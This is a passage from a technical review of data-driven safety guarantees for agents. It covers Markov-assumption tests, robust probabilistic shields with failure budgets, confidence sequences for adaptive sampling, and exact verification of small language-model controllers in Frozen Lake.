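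Baheri and Wei calculate how much a limited violation raises the bound. Suppose that for each state and call, the distributions after different transcripts are at most η apart in L1 distance. Adding η to every radius keeps the bound valid and raises it by at most nη/2 over n steps. With 16 steps and η = 0.01, the increase is up to 0.08, which is most of a risk budget of 0.10. For the hot and cool machines, η is 0.4, so the limit on the increase is too large to be useful.

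They also used the logs to test statistically, for each pair of state and call with enough data, the assumption that the distribution of the next state does not depend on the previous state. They found no dependence in any of the 160 testable pairs on the grid, or in the 15 from a simulated file system in which the agent needs confirmation before it changes protected files. When they removed "has confirmation" from the state, they detected dependence in 4 of 7 pairs.

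Passing this test proves little, because it covers only calls that occur often in the logs and misses any influence from further back than one step. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, the grid had no pairs left with enough data, and the test caught only 2 of the 7 pairs in the deliberately flawed model. They conclude that the test can refute a choice of facts but can't certify one. An engineer who revises the facts after a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the theorem assumes that the state definition does not depend on the data.

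### Other shields from data

The guarantee of a data-driven shield depends on its rule for allowing actions. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute intervals for the transition probabilities from a fixed dataset. Their shield allows an action if the safest continuation keeps the risk below a threshold under the worst distributions in the intervals, without counting risks already taken.

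Like the older shields that check each action separately, this shield does not bound the risk of every scheduler it permits. For example, with exact probabilities and a threshold of 0.6, it allows the machine to continue at every visit because rushing afterwards would keep the risk at 0.55. If the machine always continues, however, the risk exceeds 0.6.

The shield can still be useful. In tests on four benchmark problems, learning methods generally performed better with it than without it when data were scarce. In a Pacman model with 118,000 states, the average score of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

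Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do bound the risk of every permitted scheduler. Their shield tracks a failure budget, which is the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst distribution in the intervals. No state may get a budget below its lowest achievable risk.

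For the machine with exact probabilities and λ = 0.58, the agent may continue once and carry a budget of (0.58 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.543 into "running". A second certain "continue" would leave only 0.49, less than the 0.5 needed for rushing. If the data allow q up to 0.25, even one "continue" followed by "rush" could fail with probability 0.6, above λ, so the agent must either rush with certainty at once or mix the two actions.

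The budgets show in advance how the agent will divide the risk between runs, information that a filter can't get from the history and the proposed action alone. With the budgets, the shield can allow every scheduler that is safe for all distributions in the intervals. When there are few observations, the intervals are wide, and sometimes no scheduler meets this condition.

In the paper's experiments, which used 10 to 20,000 samples per state–action pair, the robust shields met the required safety level whenever there was enough data to build them. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often fell short of that level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The evaluation used only 15 episodes for each configuration and three random seeds, so the theorem is much stronger evidence for the guarantee than these measurements are.

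### Collecting data until the answer is clear

Kueffner and colleagues show that alternating between sampling and checking until the bounds are narrow enough can invalidate the guarantee. A standard 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recomputes it as the data come in has many chances to get an interval that misses the true probability, and may stop sampling when that happens. For the usual types of interval, they prove that there are cases where the interval is certain to miss the true probability at some point if sampling never ends.

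According to the paper, most earlier methods of this kind for MDPs make this mistake, so their correctness proofs fail. One exception divides the allowed error probability among the rounds, but this makes the intervals wider than necessary.

The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of sets that all contain the true distribution at once with probability at least 1 − α. One construction works as follows:

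1. Before each observation, predict the next outcome from the earlier ones.
2. For each candidate distribution, divide the probability that the predictions gave to all outcomes so far by the probability that the candidate gives to them.
3. Reject the candidate once this ratio exceeds 1/α.

For the true distribution, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, the true distribution is always among the remaining candidates, and this guarantee holds whenever the user stops.

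The tool by Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of the gain comes from updating the bounds during sampling, which lets the program choose where to sample next. Choosing samples this way requires access to the running system or a simulator. Baheri and Wei instead work with existing logs and fix the sample sizes beforehand.

### Checking one fixed controller

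A different approach is to check a particular controller. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for language models in small environments with known probabilities. Their program describes the current state to the language model and asks for an action. It adds all possible next states and asks again in each one. With fixed random seeds, the same description always produces the same action, so the result is a Markov chain, which Storm checks.

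One environment is Frozen Lake, a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of five small open models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98. The fifth, Mistral 7B, fell in with probability 0, but it could reach only four cells, so it never got to the goal either. A controller trained by reinforcement learning fell in with probability 0.18.

These numbers are exact, and for this controller they are far more informative than a worst case over all schedulers. But they hold only for the same language model with the same prompt, seed and method of reading its answers. Each is only a lower bound on the environment's V. Mistral's result of 0 no longer applies if an operator switches to one of the other models, which fall in almost every time.
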